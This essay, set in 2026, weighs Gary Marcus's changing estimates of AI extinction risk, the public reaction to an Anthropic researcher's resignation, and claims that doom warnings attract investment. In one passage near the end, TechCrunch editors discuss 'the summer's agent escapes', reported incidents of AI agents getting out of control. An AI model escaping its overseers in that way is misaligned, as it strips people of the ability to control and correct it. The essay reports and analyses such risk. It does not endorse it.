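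Jacob Coxon announced on Tuesday 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger backed him within hours and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, supported Coxon's account.

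Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators, according to Axios. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill.

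Very little of what Coxon said was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post with earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw it. The evidence of danger grew less than a hundredfold between February and September, though it did grow, particularly during the summer.

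Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills may have more readily believed that the companies were endangering them in other ways. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, the size of the audience gave critics no reason to raise or lower their estimates.

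Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was different because it was evidence about control, which had mattered a great deal to Marcus in 2025. It frightened Marcus that people at the companies could believe AI might kill everyone and keep building it, but he didn't treat their belief as a reason to expect extinction.

### Does Marcus argue against whoever is loudest?

Marcus told people not to worry much about extinction in June 2023 and September 2026, when it was in the headlines, but raised his estimate in July 2025, when it wasn't. A reader could conclude that he takes whichever position is less popular at the time.

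The theory fits the other occasions less well. In March 2023 alarm was growing quickly, and Marcus added to it by amplifying Hinton's remark and signing the letter. By the autumn of 2024 it had died down. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, writes that the panic had settled once the shock of ChatGPT wore off and chatbots were telling people to put glue on pizza. A contrarian would then have reminded everyone of the danger, but Marcus published a book that accused companies of exaggerating it.

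He therefore leaned against prevailing opinion on three of the five occasions. If he had chosen sides by coin toss, he would have had a 50 percent chance of doing so at least three times. Five occasions are too few to prove much, and someone else might classify them differently, but they give no reason to think he is a contrarian about extinction.

He has been more consistent in distrusting AI companies. He criticised the executives who signed the extinction statement, those who fought SB 1047, Musk in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. This distrust may have affected his estimates a little. He is suspicious of warnings of doom from company staff, but Musk's apparent indifference to doom made him more afraid of it. Distrust can still be a reasonable basis for an estimate if the danger comes from the people one distrusts.

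### Does talk of doom bring in money?

Marcus also wrote in September 2026 that a decade of "Doomer" talk had, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever such people warn that AI will kill everyone, he said, "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more". In his 2024 book he had accused the companies themselves of using such talk, but now he was blaming people who mostly mean it.

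Several writers made similar arguments that autumn. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents the warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents impress investors. The media scholar Serazio (2026) is more careful in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology that could end civilisation can presumably also handle everyday tasks such as email.

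Some investors do reason like this. Peck (2026) interviewed analysts for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that attention of this kind is "what you want" when promoting a share sale. The danger could even raise demand, because if AI threatens companies and governments, they may have to buy more of it to defend themselves.

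The early history of the industry supports Marcus better than anything that happened in 2026. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and presented it as the more safety-minded company. People who were afraid of AI therefore helped create at least two of the companies that now lead the field.

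But Marcus's claim about venture capitalists is much stronger than that, and the evidence for it is poor. Peck's article contains about as much evidence against it as for it. Singh also said that investors were looking mainly at revenue, and Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Talk of doom neither deters nor attracts investors who ignore it. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported that some thought such talk could backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares.

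The years between the alarms of 2023 and 2026 are a bigger problem for the claim that warnings attract investment. If they did, investment should have slowed when the warnings faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, described a public that had moved on from the subject. Yet Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars were invested between the two alarms. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, became about eight times as valuable in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

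Altman's statements count against the theory that he used fear of AI to raise money. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By late 2023, with much more money at stake, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Even if he had used fear to raise money early on and then no longer needed it, fear can't explain the billions that came later.

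When alarm and investment did rise together, a simpler explanation is that more capable models caused both. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 prompted the pause letter and also persuaded investors that the technology worked. Investors would probably have reached that conclusion without the letter.

### What the people he criticises can answer

Coxon had anticipated the accusation, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in the thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press to sound sensible. If that is true, the companies are doing almost the opposite of using doom to advertise.

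Coxon's conduct supports him, since he gave up his job over his view, as Anthony Ha pointed out in a discussion among TechCrunch's editors reported in ifeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Another editor, Sean O'Kane, thought the summer's agent escapes looked too embarrassing to be publicity. Hubinger's statement is also hard to read as an advertisement, since few companies would choose to tell prospective shareholders that they have no plan for controlling their main product.

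These are good answers to the charge of insincerity, but Marcus didn't accuse Coxon of being insincere. He was talking about the consequences of warnings, and even a sincere one can make a company look impressive.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer about the consequences of their warnings. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and if they succeed, much of the money invested in it will be lost. In September 2026 the warnings produced proposals for a ban and a bipartisan bill. Whether that hurts the companies more than the publicity helps them depends on what Congress does. Marcus can fairly say that the companies are still growing after ten years of warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that nobody knows how much larger the companies would be without them.

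In 2025 Marcus raised his estimate because a reckless person had acquired too much power over AI. In 2026 he wrote that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove among the worst things humanity has ever done, because of the power they had gained. If AI is more dangerous when irresponsible people have more power over it, and such people had gained more by 2026, his estimate should have risen again, but he didn't say whether it had.

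### How little timing can prove

Anyone who looks for a political motive behind a statement about AI will usually find a political event close to it in time. Suppose an important event happens every two months, and a statement looks suspicious if it comes within two weeks before or after one. About 46 percent of all statements would then look suspicious by chance. Even if a critic with a political motive always spoke within those weeks, the timing would only roughly double the odds that he had one. If any of 1,200 bills can count as the event, almost any statement will fall near one, so its timing is no evidence of a motive.

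Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay against using p(doom) in policy in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. The bill may have influenced the essay's timing without changing their views, since their argument applies to any restriction that relies on such estimates and they have continued to make it long after Newsom vetoed the bill.

Statements that go against a person's interests are better evidence of what they believe, so LeCun's criticism of LLMs while at Meta should carry more weight than his criticism of SB 1047. Marcus's interests are harder to identify because he sells books and subscriptions to readers who enjoy his attacks on the industry, and both alarm and scorn could please them.

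What critics discuss also depends on what they are asked, so a change of topic doesn't by itself show a change in their estimates. In June 2023 AFP asked Marcus about extinction because Altman and others had just signed a statement about it. Senators wrote to him that month with questions about copyright, among other things, so he wrote about copyright. In September 2026 he was answering Coxon's claim about the next five years, so he had little reason to mention any longer-term estimate.
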